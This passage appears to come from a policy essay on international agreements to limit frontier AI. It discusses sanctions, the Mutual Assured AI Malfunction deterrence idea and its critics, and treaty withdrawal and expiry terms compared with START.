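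Automatic sanctions would be most credible against middle powers and companies. A penalty on one of the two leading countries would also hurt the countries that imposed it, so they might find reasons not to act. Smaller steps are more credible, and Daley suggests extra inspections first, then suspending reciprocal market access. Even so, Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties outside trade and finance worked better with enforcement, which gives drafters a reason to include penalties from the start.

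Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputation to be great powers' main reason to comply if they cannot halt one another's development. That is plausible for countries that expect to keep trading for decades, but much less so for a government that thinks it is months from a permanent lead.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrent that doesn't depend on a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has four steps:

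1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate the others.
2. Its rivals know this and watch its AI projects closely.
3. If a project seems close to success, they sabotage it, with covert action or cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort.
4. Each country expects this, so none makes an open bid for sole control.

Under MAIM, states threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

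The main criticism concerns the first condition. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington with its R1 model in January 2025. A country could also mistake a rival's new cloud service for a superintelligence project and attack it, or notice a real project too late. Each side might strike early because it fears the other will. Spying would add to the tension, since spies who measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

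The second condition may not last either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles will be the only threat left. A government might doubt that its rival would risk a war over a data centre, and go ahead with its project. Force can also lead a government to continue a programme in secret. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into secret nuclear work.

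In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an overwhelming advantage. They argue that the urge to sabotage will exist anyway, and that the right precautions could turn it into stable deterrence. They are probably right about the urge, but that makes reliable information more important, because a government that expects to attack on a guess endangers everyone. Inspections and the incident channel could reduce the guessing. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a reason for rivals to accept monitoring than as a substitute for an agreement.

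### Expiry and withdrawal

Governments will hesitate to sign a limit that they can't escape if it stops making sense. Finke compares the exit terms of earlier treaties and considers START perhaps the closest model. In that 1991 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons and to let each other check. Article XVII set a term of 15 years, with the option of a five-year extension. Either country could leave earlier if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had endangered its supreme interests. Finke uses the same kind of exit in a proposal for AI, but with a shorter term:

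| | START (1991) | New START (2010) | Finke's AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Extension | 5 years | Up to 5 years | 2 years |
| Notice to withdraw | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months |

A 15-year term would suit AI badly. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it falls 243-fold in five years and about 14 million-fold in 15. Even in a five-year agreement, the parties would need to revise the cap several times.

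Finke sets the notice period at four months because the fastest builders so far have taken about that long to finish a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period would need to change if construction got faster. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

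"Extraordinary events" is a loose test because the departing country decides for itself whether it has met the test. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. An AI agreement could name the events that count, such as a non-member building a cluster above a certain size, and require the departing country to show the other members its evidence.

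Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 without withdrawing, after accusing the United States of breaking the treaty, which has since expired. A suspension can leave the other party bound by a treaty's limits but unable to check whether the suspending party is following them. Drafters of an AI agreement could close this gap by treating a refusal to admit inspectors as notice of withdrawal if it lasts, say, 30 days.

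None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets criteria for judging whether its purpose has been achieved. This omission matters more for AI, because most supporters of a limit want to lift it once development is safe. Finke proposes that the agreement create an organisation to write conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would have five years to accept the conditions. If they did not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

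This lets the restrictions start before anyone has settled the hardest scientific questions. It also rewards delay, since a government that wants the limit to lapse can reject every condition and then refuse the extension. Developers who expect this could spend the last year preparing for a huge training run. Finke would prefer a cap that rises in stages, which would make any single date less important.

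A party that leaves an AI agreement may already own all the chips it needs and could start training the same day, whereas one that leaves an arms treaty may need years to build more missiles. The notice period should therefore include continued inspections, a ban on moving chips from declared sites, and an early meeting of the remaining members to decide whether to keep the limit without the departing party.
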